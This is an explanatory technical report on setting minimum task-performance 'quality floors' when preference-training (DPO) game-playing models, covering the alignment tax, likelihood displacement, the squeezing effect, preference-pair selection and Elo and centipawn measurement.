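# Quality floors in preference training: checking that a game-playing model still plays well after alignment fine-tuning

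## What a quality floor is and why preference training needs one

A quality floor is a minimum level of task performance, set before a model is trained to behave differently, that the model must still reach afterwards. In this report, the task is playing a game, and the method is preference training, which fine-tunes the model on pairs of outputs with the better one labelled. Preference training needs a floor because it can improve the targeted behaviour while making the model worse at the game.

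In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a chess model to play in whatever style a user describes in ordinary words, and preference training made it follow the descriptions more closely. When the model was asked to push its pawns aggressively, its share of pawn moves rose from 29 to 32 percent after this training, but its strength fell from 1819 to 1742 Elo, a rating scale on which the difference between two players corresponds to an expected score. Against the test opponent, an engine limited to 2000 Elo, that is a drop from about 26 points per hundred games to about 18, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. With no style request, the rating hardly changed, from 1792 to 1797. Whether the model still plays well enough depends on which of those ratings counts and how large a drop its owner had agreed to accept, neither of which is determined by the training itself.

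"Quality floor" is not the name of a standard procedure for game-playing models. The parts of a quality floor come from several fields, including constrained optimization, equivalence testing in statistics, game ratings and research on forgetting in neural networks. Perhaps the closest published recipe is *Acquire, Repair, Preserve* (2026), which trains a small dialogue-game agent first on successful episodes and then on preference pairs. Its title names preserving old skills as a separate task, but a training stage can aim to preserve skill without setting a minimum for it.

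### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Preference training uses a set of comparisons, each with a prompt, two outputs and a label for the better output. The label can come from a person or a rule. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) used a console game in which a character runs from a starting point to one of three launch pads. Their rule ranked recorded runs that reached the designer's preferred pad highest, followed by runs that reached another pad and then runs that reached none. If two runs were otherwise equal, the quicker one ranked higher. In each of Badanin's pairs, both halves contain the same moves from the same human game. The preferred half comes with a description that fits the game and the rejected half with a description of another game, so nothing in the pair indicates whether a move is good or bad chess.

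A common way to learn from such pairs is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues set out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). It needs a second model, the reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. For a prompt x with preferred output w and rejected output l, the loss is

loss = −log σ( β·log( π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x) ) − β·log( π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x) ) )

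Here π(w|x) is the probability of output w under the model in training, π_ref(w|x) is its probability under the reference model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The whole quantity inside σ is the preference gap. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs by raising this gap.

A small β lets the model move far from the reference model and rewards it for doing so, while a large β keeps it close. At the first step the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1, the gap is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the preferred output and halves that of the rejected one. With β = 0.5, the gap becomes 0.69 and the loss drops to 0.41. With β = 0.1, the same change gives a gap of only 0.14 and a loss of 0.63. To reach a gap of 0.69 at β = 0.1, training would have to shift the odds between the two outputs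 by a factor of 1,024 rather than 4. In *Lecture 6* of an online course on the subject, Lambert warns that the model can over-optimize when β is small.

The DPO loss is derived from the older objective used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a reward model r to human comparisons, then trains the main model to maximize the expected reward minus β times KL(π‖π_ref), where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The exact solution multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Solving for the reward gives β·log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of human choice, the probability that a person prefers output w to output l is σ(r(w) − r(l)). The prompt-only term cancels in the subtraction,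 and the negative logarithm of the resulting probability is the DPO loss. Because this loss expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, DPO doesn't need a separately trained reward model.

This derivation does not take winning into account. It considers only how the probabilities of the two outputs change relative to each other, and Lambert points out that even the preferred output can become less likely during training, provided that the probability of the rejected one falls faster. Play may well improve if the pairs happen to favour good play, but if they carry no information about it, as in the chess case, any change in how well the model plays is a side effect.

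### The floor as a constraint

Write A(model) for the alignment gain, the measured improvement in the behaviour that preference training targets, and Q(model) for task quality. With a floor, the problem becomes:

maximize A(model) subject to Q(model) ≥ Q_min

In the launch-pad game, A could be the increase in the share of runs that end at the favoured pad, and Q the share that end at any pad. Before preference training, Jelley and colleagues' fine-tuned agent reached some pad in 89 percent of runs. If Q_min were 85 percent, a later version that always headed for the favoured pad but failed to reach any pad in one run out of five would have a Q of 80 percent and fail, however much A had risen.

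Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, pose a similar problem for language models. They maximize a weighted sum of some rewards while keeping the expected value of each remaining reward above a threshold, which they call a minimum performance requirement. Their proofs assume that at least one policy exceeds every threshold by some margin. If a floor is higher than the model can reach, the problem has no solution. Their thresholds apply to scores from learned reward models, which estimate what people want, whereas a floor for a game-playing model can use actual game results.

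Maximizing a weighted sum of the two goals, Q + k·A, can make it impossible to choose a compromise between them by adjusting the weight k. *IncentRL* (2026) gives a small exact example with one decision and two actions. The first action fits the preference perfectly but earns nothing on the task, so A = 0 and Q = 0. The second earns the full task return, Q = 1, with a preference penalty of log 4, so A is about −1.39. The second action has the higher sum when 1 − 1.39k is positive, or k is below about 0.72. The task return is therefore 1 at k = 0.71 and 0 at k = 0.73. A trainer willing to accept a return of 0.8 for better behaviour can't get it by tuning k, because all mixtures of the two actions tie at the switching point and a single action is best at every other k. Maximizing A subject to Q ≥ 0.8 does give that compromise, with the second action taken 80 percent of the time.

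This calculation is for a toy problem rather than a training run, but the general difficulty also applies to training. A weight is an exchange rate between quality and behaviour, and nobody can tell from it how much quality will be left. Methods that solve the constrained problem often use weights too, but they adjust the weights during training according to whether the model meets the requirement.

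A penalty on distance from the reference model looks more like a floor, and the objective behind DPO already contains one. A model that hasn't moved from the reference can't have got worse, but a small movement can still do damage. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) gives an inequality that bounds the damage, which it applies to the knowledge a language model stores. If a score depends smoothly enough on the model's output distribution, the score can change by at most a constant times the square root of half the KL divergence. For the expected result of a game, which lies between 0 and 1, the constant is 1. A divergence of 0.0005 nats (the natural unit of KL) per move adds up to 0.02 over forty moves. Half of that is 0.01, whose square root is 0.1, so the inequality still permits a loss of ten points per hundred games. Halving the permitted loss means cutting the divergence to a quarter.

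That is a worst case, and most changes of this size would do far less harm. But the penalty is the same for a harmless switch of opening and a new habit of leaving the queen undefended if both shift probability by the same amount. The penalty also hinders improvement. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a KL divergence into parts and shows that penalizing it preserves a model's incorrect answers along with the correct ones.

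Experimental results support this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that InstructGPT models scored lower after training on two reading-comprehension benchmarks, DROP and SQuAD. Increasing the KL penalty reduced the reward significantly and never fully restored the benchmark scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such penalties as soft constraints, which shrink the whole update without removing the part that interferes with existing skills. A distance penalty may still be a good way to stay above a floor, but finding out requires measuring Q.

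### The alignment tax

The usual name for the loss is the alignment tax. Sun and colleagues define it as a difference of scores on the same evaluation:

tax = Q(before alignment training) − Q(after alignment training)

The tax is positive when the model loses quality and negative when it improves. If the floor is the old model's quality minus a margin, defined as the largest loss the trainer declared acceptable in advance, then the new model clears the floor exactly when its tax is no larger than the margin.

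The formula leaves two choices open, the first of which is the starting point. Sun and colleagues measure from the pretrained model, before any safety training. Badanin's chess model was rated 1837 Elo after pretraining, 1792 after supervised training on style descriptions and 1797 after preference training. The tax without a style request is therefore 40 Elo if measured from pretraining, but −5 Elo, well within the noise, if measured over preference training alone.

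The other choice is which task to test. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, ran preference training on a language model with about four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and tested it on three tasks built around company filings. Before the main runs, Yuan set five percentage points as the largest acceptable change. Accuracy at extracting fields from a text fell by 0.55 points, which met the criterion. Accuracy at writing structured tool calls fell by an average of 3.5 points, which was within the bound, but the estimate was too uncertain to pass the test. Accuracy at choosing one of five routing labels fell by 30 points. The average drop across the three tasks was about 11 points, which is far from the result on any of them. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise finds that the alignment tax depends on how one trains and evaluates, and recommends measuring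 safety, fit to preferences and usefulness together instead of assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

The term was in use by 2021, when Askell, Bai and colleagues discussed "alignment taxes/bonuses" in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. When they gave language models a long prompt of exemplary conversations, small models got worse at writing Python, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters got better. In early 2022 Ouyang and colleagues reported a tax from RLHF on several public benchmarks. They reduced it by mixing in updates on the original pretraining text, although performance on DROP, SQuAD and translation still lagged. Part of their worry was that people might pass over a method with a high tax and keep using capable but unaligned models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) again found severe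 taxes in small models, and none on its language benchmarks at 13 and 52 billion parameters. Badanin's chess model has 210 million parameters, so the better results from the larger models may not apply to it.

### Why games, and what they leave out

Measuring Q is the hard part for a general assistant. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write and judge outputs, and their labellers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. In a game, the rules determine who won without relying on anyone's opinion. They also determine whether each move was legal, which is important when testing language models. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026), language models played complete games on an initially empty board, and an illegal or unreadable move lost the game at once. A model with 1.5 billion parameters forfeited 121 of its 160 games before training. After reinforcement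 learning on single moves (skill training, not preference training), it forfeited none of 154.

The same experiment compared every move with perfect play, and the trained model found a perfect move 77 percent of the time in completed games. Chess is too large to solve exactly, but engines far stronger than the model can approximate perfect play. Their evaluations give each move a centipawn loss, which is how much worse it is than the engine's best move, in hundredths of a pawn. Under the pawn-pushing request, the average loss of Badanin's model rose from 217 to 242, so its moves got worse as well as its results.

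Games are also easy to repeat. This matters because luck can hide a small drop in strength over a few dozen games, and a floor is of little use if playing enough games to detect the drop is impractical. Jelley and colleagues ran their base agent through 1,000 episodes to see where it ended up. Badanin's set-up plays 12,000 games in ten minutes on one machine with four graphics processors when the opponent is another neural network.

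Games leave out most of what people mean by alignment. Askell and colleagues define an aligned assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, and a count of pawn moves measures none of those. Following a style request is only a stand-in for alignment. It is similar in that somebody wants a behaviour that the original training did not reliably produce, but here A is easy to count and the consequence of a mistake is a lost game. For honesty, people disagree about what A should measure, and a floor on Q does not resolve that disagreement.

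A loss of strength is also not always a fault. A player who asks for an all-out attack with sacrifices may be content with an opponent who loses more often. Badanin used five signals to choose among training runs, and one of them favoured runs whose rating dropped more under that request, on the assumption that the drop reflected faithful play. A floor on the same rating would have rejected those runs before they could be compared.

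## How preference training damages task skill

Lambert points out that DPO can make even the preferred output less likely. This can happen because the preference gap, β·(Δw − Δl), depends only on the difference between Δw and Δl, the changes in the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected outputs since the start of training.

Suppose β = 0.1 and, in one chess position, training lowers the preferred move's log-probability by 2 and the rejected move's by 10. The gap is 0.1 × (−2 + 10) = 0.8 and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.37, which looks like success on a training chart. But the preferred move is now about 7 times less likely. If the model used to play it 50 percent of the time and the rejected move 30 percent, it now plays the preferred move about 7 percent of the time and the rejected move almost never. The other 93 percent goes to moves that used to make up 20 percent. The pair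 contains no information about those moves, some of which may lose a piece.

The loss also measures progress relative to the reference model rather than against an absolute standard. Suppose the reference model plays the preferred move 1 percent of the time and the rejected one 50 percent. If training changes these to 2 and 20 percent, the loss at β = 0.1 falls to 0.62, but the model still plays the rejected move ten times as often. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that a model can keep favouring the rejected output, because the updates shrink as its improvement over the reference model grows. They add that the exact RLHF solution can also favour the rejected output, because it trades off reward against closeness to the reference model.

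### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where training reduces the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred outputs. The displacement is benign if the outputs that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In chess, a shift from one sound developing move to another would be benign, while a shift to a blunder would be catastrophic.

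Researchers had previously attributed falls in the preferred answer's probability to limited model capacity, long outputs or the number of training pairs. To rule these out, Razin and colleagues trained models of up to eight billion parameters on a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained most. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this did no harm because the probability moved mostly to variants with the same meaning, such as a lower-case "yes".

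A language model scores each token (a word or piece of a word) by taking the inner product of its internal state with that token's vector, then converts the scores into probabilities. A DPO step on a one-token pair pushes the internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's, so whatever the two vectors have in common cancels. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have a lot in common, so the remaining direction may have little to do with saying no, and any token whose vector lines up with it gains probability.

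For longer outputs, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, which they call CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity):

CHES(w, l) = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

H_w is the sum of the model's internal states along the preferred output, H_l is the same sum for the rejected output, and the angle brackets denote an inner product. A high score means the model represents the two outputs similarly. The score was tested by sorting a standard set of chat preferences by it, taking groups of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking, and training a model on each group. The higher the group's score, the further the probability of the preferred outputs fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement. Reading through the pairs for near-duplicates is therefore a poor check.

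Displacement is a reasonable worry when a pair consists of two moves in the same position, because they share the entire game up to that point. The theory's implications for Badanin's chess pairs are less clear, because Razin and colleagues analyse two outputs for one prompt, while Badanin used one sequence of moves with two different prompts.

Displacement can weaken the behaviour that the pairs are meant to teach. Razin and colleagues trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of each model's own answers. Refusals ranked above compliance, and a reward model broke ties. Both models already refused most requests, so in more than 70 percent of pairs both answers were refusals. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted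 CHES scores prevented the drop. An extra loss term that rewards the probability of the preferred output also prevented it, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

### The squeezing effect

If both outputs in a pair become less likely, some other output must become more likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found that most of the probability goes to whichever output was already the most likely, which they call the squeezing effect. It follows from the softmax function, which converts a model's scores into probabilities. A training step that lowers the log-probability of one move reduces that move's score and raises every other move's score in proportion to its own current probability, so the most likely of the others gets the largest increase. After the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one, moves whose scores rose only slightly are less likely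 than before.

Here is one such step, of size 1, for a position with four moves. The figures are percentages.

| Move | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 80.3 | 59.5 |
| B | 20 | 13.9 | 28.0 |
| C | 9 | 5.6 | 11.3 |
| D | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Pushing down D, which the model hardly ever played, frees less than one percentage point of probability, yet A gains more than ten, nearly all of it from B and C. Pushing down A instead spreads its probability over the other three. This is why the effect is worst when the rejected output was already unlikely, as it often is when the pairs come from people or another model.

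The calculation leaves out the upward push on the preferred output. If the two outputs were single-token moves in the same position, and the model could set every score independently, the side effects of the two pushes on B and C would cancel exactly and the preferred move would gain. Real networks can't set scores independently, so displacement can still occur. In longer outputs, the two texts also give the model different contexts after the first token where they differ, so the side effects no longer cancel. Squeezing should therefore matter more for pairs of whole games or conversations than for pairs of single moves. The section on training and model selection describes a collapse after DPO on whole dialogues, which fits that expectation.

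Ren and Sutherland tracked many variants of the preferred and rejected answers during DPO and found that none became more likely. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) reports the same for programming, using 500 training examples with added variants. Correct and incorrect code both became less likely, and incorrect code fell furthest. The squeezing effect can also strengthen over training. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the rejected output keeps getting less likely, and pushing down a rarer output squeezes harder. The loss should limit this, because pairs that the model already separates well produce smaller updates. But *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports that in vision-language models this limit is often too weak for rejected outputs that are easy to tell apart.

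Squeezing can help or harm a game-playing model. If A is the best move, a model that samples its moves will play better after the first kind of push, and a model that always picks its most likely move will play the same. Squeezing does harm when the most likely move is a poor one or when the model rarely plays the correct move, as might happen with a sacrifice.

Sampling both outputs from the model in training avoids the worst squeezing, because the rejected output is never very unlikely. Ren and Sutherland offer this as a reason why such pairs often work better. But it doesn't protect against displacement, because the two outputs can still be very similar to each other. Pairs sampled from two chat models made those models refuse less, while human-labelled answers from a range of other models did not cause the drop.

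### Damage that comes from the pairs

The pairs can also teach bad play directly. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out which model minimizes the DPO loss exactly, assuming that the two sides of each pair are independent draws:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( p_w(y|x) / p_l(y|x) )^(1/β)

Here p_w(y|x) is how often output y appears on the preferred side for prompt x, and p_l(y|x) is how often it appears on the rejected side. Suppose the pairs reward an aggressive style, so a hasty pawn push appears twice as often on the preferred side as on the rejected side. At β = 0.5, the optimum multiplies the push's odds by 2² = 4 relative to a move that appears equally often on both sides. At β = 0.1, the factor is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum, but a modest imbalance in the data can still become a strong habit.

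Pan and colleagues tested how much the quality of the preferred answer matters, using a chat model with eight billion parameters. A reward model ranked five answers to each prompt, and the worst was always the rejected one. With about 4,600 prompts and low-quality preferred answers, the model's score on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, fell from 74.3 to 66.5. With the best answers as the preferred ones, it fell only to 72.3. Yet even the low-quality pairs raised the score on AlpacaEval, which judges general answer quality, from 12.7 to 15.2, so checking that score alone would have missed the damage. With a larger set of about 41,600 prompts, the low-quality pairs did not lower IFEval but raised it slightly, to 76.5.

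Changing the quality of the rejected answers made much less difference. With the best answers preferred, IFEval scores on the smaller set stayed between 71.4 and 72.7. This need not conflict with the squeezing effect, which starts from the rejected output, because squeezing depends on how likely that output is under the model. Pan and colleagues varied how good the rejected answers were, and a bad answer can still be likely.

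Most pairs also differ in ways that the trainer didn't intend. If the preferred answers happen to be longer or use another notation, the model can widen the gap by learning the length or the notation, because the loss doesn't distinguish intended differences from accidental ones. In chess, pairs that differed only in their labels led to a shortcut (see the section on Badanin's model). Such unintended lessons may do little harm on prompts like those in the pairs but a lot on a task that needs another format.

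### Uneven damage across tasks

How much skill a model loses also depends on the training method and the model. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six methods to three chat models with three to four billion parameters. They scored the models on MT-Bench, a set of conversational tasks that another language model grades out of ten. ORPO, which adds a preference penalty to supervised training and uses no reference model, lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score from 6.33 to 2.12 and Qwen3-4B's from 7.35 to 5.41, but SmolLM3-3B's only from 4.84 to 4.70. SimPO also uses no reference model, yet it raised the Llama score to 6.62, so the missing reference model can't fully explain ORPO's results. DPO moved all three averages by less than 0.15 points, but it lowered SmolLM3's writing score from 3.80 to 2.90 while raising its reasoning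 score.

Yuan examined this unevenness in much more detail for a single model, Qwen3.5-4B. The loss was DPO computed on the average log-probability per token, plus a retention term that rewards the preferred output's own probability. Yuan trained 0.034 percent of the model's parameters for 180 steps, with eight random seeds, and set the tolerance of ±5 points after pilot runs on two of the seeds and before running the other six.

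Of the 647 preference pairs, 447 paired a long analytical answer with a shorter copy from which another language model had removed numbers, dates and section references. In the other 200, the rejected answer called the wrong software tool. The three test tasks were extracting fields, writing tool calls in JSON and choosing a routing label, with 160 items each. Only the tool-call task resembled any of the preference pairs.

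| Task | Correct before (%) | Correct after (%) | Change (points) | 90% interval over items | Seeds within ±5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50 | 96.95 | −0.55 | −1.80 to +0.86 | 8 of 8 |
| JSON | 98.75 | 95.23 | −3.52 | −5.31 to −1.95 | 7 of 8 |
| Routing | 93.75 | 63.59 | −30.16 | −34.92 to −25.47 | 0 of 8 |

A task passed only if its whole interval fell inside the tolerance (see the section on testing). JSON missed by 0.31 points. Its 45 losses over the eight seeds fell on only 17 items, and in 35 of those losses the model chose the right tool but entered the wrong stock symbol. Routing accuracy ranged from 49 to 77 percent across seeds, so a single training run could have given a very different impression of the damage. The results hold without the two pilot seeds, with an average routing loss of 32.5 points.

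Yuan also split the routing failures into format breaks, where the answer doesn't begin with any of the five labels, and content errors, where the label is valid but wrong. A game-playing model can fail in the same two ways, by making an illegal move or a bad legal one. The table shows both kinds of routing failure as the preference gap grows, averaged over the eight seeds.

| Preference gap | Correct (%) | Format breaks (%) | Content errors (%) |
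|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 85.2 | 0.1 | 14.8 |
| 1.09 | 81.6 | 0.7 | 17.7 |
| 3.12 | 58.7 | 19.6 | 21.7 |
| 5.13 | 62.6 | 13.3 | 24.1 |
| 6.73 | 63.6 | 10.6 | 25.8 |

Around a gap of 3, the model began to invent labels in the right typographic style, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. About half of these format errors had disappeared by the end, which explains the partial recovery in accuracy. Content errors kept rising throughout, so someone who saw only the overall accuracy might have wrongly concluded that the model was regaining its skill.

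The same stage of training also appeared to damage extraction, mainly because the scoring was strict about format. At a gap of about 3, average accuracy was 0.616 with strict matching against the expected answer, and 0.988 after Yuan corrected the scoring to treat "1" and "Item 1" as the same section of a filing. In the first seed, 69 of the 72 apparent errors were of this kind. Yuan had noticed the problem in the pilot and set the new rule before the main runs. Still, whether "1" is correct depends on how the answer is used. A program that looks up the exact string "Item 1" would fail on it, and 0.616 would be the right accuracy for that use.

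The preferred outputs were about as likely at the end of training as at the start, so likelihood displacement on the training pairs doesn't explain these losses. At least 96 percent of the gap between preferred and rejected outputs came from making the rejected ones less likely. At a gap of 7, the average probability per token of the rejected text has fallen by a factor of about a million. Routing still lost 30 points, so an anchor on the preferred outputs evidently doesn't guarantee skill on tasks outside the pairs.

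The correct answers to the test items became less likely, by 0.15 nats per token for extraction, 1.04 for JSON and 1.47 for routing. Accuracy fell in the same order but not in proportion. The log-probability of correct answers fell only 1.4 times as far for routing as for JSON, while accuracy fell more than eight times as far. The gap is also hard to compare between set-ups, because it averaged about 7 on the compressed model that Yuan trained and about 3 when Yuan attached the same trained parameters to the uncompressed model. Neither the gap nor the drop in log-probability can therefore replace testing the model on the task.

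Yuan tentatively attributes the damage to format. Most of the pairs reward long prose, and routing, which needs a bare label, is furthest from that. Extraction doesn't fit this explanation well, because the model kept that skill even though its format didn't appear in the pairs either. Familiar material may have helped, since at least 81 of the 160 extraction items shared a company and filing section with the sources of the pairs. Three tasks are too few to separate these explanations. The study also has no control run without the retention term, so it doesn't show whether that term limited the damage or caused some of it. It covers only one small model, trained on synthetic pairs whose two responses were easy to tell apart.

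### Scoring pairs for the risk of forgetting

If some preference pairs do more damage than others, a trainer could try to remove the most harmful ones before training. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) give each pair three risk scores that can be computed without any training.

The first uses the difference between the two outputs' average log-probabilities per token under the reference model. A large difference in either direction counts as risky. If the reference model already strongly favours the preferred output, the model has little left to learn and the update mostly adds drift. If it strongly favours the rejected output, reversing that preference requires a large change to the parameters. Kim and colleagues found the first case worse and, for their main model, gave it three times the weight of the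 second.

The second score is the difference in length. The preference gap sums contributions from every token, so when the preferred answer is much longer, the model can widen the gap by making all tokens in both answers slightly more likely, regardless of content. When the rejected answer is much longer, the model can widen the gap by making them all slightly less likely. The third score measures how much a pair's vocabulary overlaps with that of general benchmark tasks, giving more weight to distinctive words. Kim and colleagues expected high overlap to make the new training interfere with old skills.

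To see what each score predicts, the researchers divided a large set of chat preferences into five equal groups by risk and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each group separately. They measured forgetting as the average drop in points on five benchmarks of knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, programming and mathematics. They measured alignment gain as the increase in how often the model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one on unseen pairs.

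| Risk score | Forgetting, lowest-risk group | Forgetting, highest-risk group | Gain, lowest-risk group | Gain, highest-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model's preference | 0.08 | 3.48 | 3.33 | 1.75 |
| Length difference | 0.38 | 2.19 | 3.20 | 3.12 |
| Vocabulary overlap | 0.95 | 0.85 | 3.80 | 1.67 |

The first two scores predict forgetting. Vocabulary overlap predicts how well the model learns the preferences but, contrary to the argument about interference, does not predict forgetting.

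Kim and colleagues then added the three scores and kept the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest total. The next table gives forgetting, followed by alignment gain, for two models and two kinds of preference.

| Model and preference | All pairs | Random 5% | Lowest-risk 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, helpfulness | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.09 / 3.16 | 0.86 / 4.61 |
| Llama, harmlessness | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.93 / 10.82 |
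| Qwen, helpfulness | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.38 / 3.39 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | 1.49 / 8.06 | 0.70 / 3.46 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

The filtered set beats the full set on both measures every time, but much of the protection comes from training on less data. A random 5 percent achieves more than half of the reduction in forgetting in every row, and nearly all of it for Llama on harmlessness. The most reliable benefit of selecting pairs by risk score rather than at random is a larger alignment gain from the same small number of pairs.

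These averages also hide uneven losses, as Yuan's did. Training Llama on all the helpfulness pairs lowered its score by about 10 points on IFEval and 9 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, but by less than 3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Training it on the filtered pairs lowered its IFEval score by 2 points and raised its GSM8K score slightly.

The scores would need to be adapted for games. Both halves of Badanin's pairs contain the same moves, so their length difference is always zero, and vocabulary overlap means little for chess notation. The reference model's preference is easy to compute for any pair of moves, but a low score doesn't make a pair safe. Two near-identical refusals can have the same length and almost the same probability, so they would count as low-risk here, yet training on such pairs made the models of Razin and colleagues refuse less.

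## Measuring how well a model plays

A quality floor needs a measure based on actual games, because neither the training loss nor the preference gap shows whether a model still plays well. The simplest measure is the match score, which is the share of available points the model wins against a fixed opponent, with a draw worth half a win. It detects weaknesses only if that opponent can exploit them. Each game also provides little information, because sixty moves are recorded only as a win, a draw or a loss.

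### Elo and its error bar

A match score means little to someone who doesn't know how strong the opponent was. The Elo scale corrects for this by assuming that a player rated R, facing an opponent rated R_opp, has an expected score of

S = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_opp − R)/400))

Taking the reciprocal and subtracting 1 gives (1 − S)/S = 10^((R_opp − R)/400). Taking logarithms and solving for R then gives the rating:

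R = R_opp + 400·log10( S/(1 − S) )

Suppose a model's score S is 24 percent over 1,000 games against an opponent rated 2000. Then S/(1 − S) is 0.316, and its base-10 logarithm is −0.50. Multiplying by 400 gives −200, so the model's rating is about 1800.

If there are no draws, the standard error of the score over N games is √(S(1 − S)/N), which is 0.0135 here. Multiplying by the slope of the rating formula, 400/(ln 10 · S(1 − S)), converts this to Elo. At a score of 24 percent, each percentage point corresponds to about 9.5 Elo, so the standard error is 12.9 Elo and the 95 percent interval is ±1.96 standard errors, or ±25 Elo.

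| Games | 95% interval (Elo) |
|---|---|
| 100 | ±80 |
| 400 | ±40 |
| 1,000 | ±25 |
| 4,000 | ±13 |
| 10,000 | ±8 |

Playing four times as many games halves the interval on a model's rating. The difference between two models' ratings has a wider interval, ±36 if each plays 1,000 games.

Draws narrow the interval because they make results vary less from game to game. Badanin's pretrained model won 139 games, drew 283 and lost 577, for a score of 28 percent. The interval is about ±19 Elo, but it would be ±24 Elo if the model had reached the same score without draws.

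The formula also assumes the games are independent, which can fail when both sides always choose their top-ranked move. The bots in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) played this way after the first five moves, and their games often repeated. If every game in a 1,000-game match occurred four times, the match would contain only 250 independent results, and the true interval would be ±50 rather than ±25.

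The opponent should also be reasonably close to the model in strength. Badanin tested C1, a language model that reasons about chess in text, against the engine Stockfish set to 2000 Elo. C1 drew 12 of 1,000 games and won none, which gives it a rating of about 1110. One more draw would have raised that rating by 14 points, compared with half a point if the model had scored 24 percent.

### Centipawn loss and win probability

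Scoring every move gets more information out of each game. *VAM* (2026), which trains language models to play chess, defines the centipawn loss of a move as

loss = max(0, E_before − E_after)

Here E_before and E_after are an engine's evaluations of the position before and after the move, in centipawns from the mover's side. The engine sometimes rates the position higher after the move, and the maximum keeps the loss from going negative when it does. A forced mate has no natural value in pawns, so *VAM* counts it as 1,000 centipawns and caps other evaluations too.

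Losses can be averaged by game or by move. If a model loses one game in 20 moves with an average loss of 150 per move, then draws another in 80 moves with an average loss of 20, weighting the games equally gives 85, while weighting the moves equally gives 46. The average by move looks better because the bad game had fewer moves.

Centipawn loss can detect weaker play even when the opponent doesn't take advantage of it. But it depends on which positions arise, and an average doesn't show whether the losses came while the game was still close. Badanin's preference-trained model had nearly the same average loss under two style requests, 274 and 280, but its ratings differed by 70 points, at 1717 and 1647 respectively.

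Converting evaluations into winning chances deals with part of this problem. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, use a formula from the chess site Lichess, which simplifies to

win chance (%) = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368·c))

where c is the evaluation in centipawns. A move that turns an even position into one three pawns down costs 300 centipawns and 25 percentage points of winning chances. Slipping from ten pawns ahead to seven also costs 300 centipawns but less than 5 points. On Lichess's cutoffs, a drop of 10 points is an inaccuracy, 20 a mistake and 30 a blunder, so the first move is a mistake and the second isn't even an inaccuracy.

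Centipawn-loss figures from different set-ups are hard to compare. The University at Buffalo's course notes *CSE702 Week 2+* plot average loss against the ratings of human players and find a nearly straight line. With each blunder capped at four pawns, players rated around 1400 at the 2024 Chess Olympiad lost about 50 centipawns per move. Badanin's models, rated about 1800 on Stockfish's scale, lose more than 200. Different caps, mate values and rating scales probably explain much of the gap, so a quality floor based on centipawn loss only makes sense if the same engine and settings score both the old and new models.

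### Move agreement and puzzles

A test that requires less computation counts how often the model picks the engine's first choice in a fixed set of positions. Among human players, this share also rises almost linearly with rating, but the top group in the University at Buffalo notes, with an average rating of 2770, matched the engine only about 65 percent of the time.

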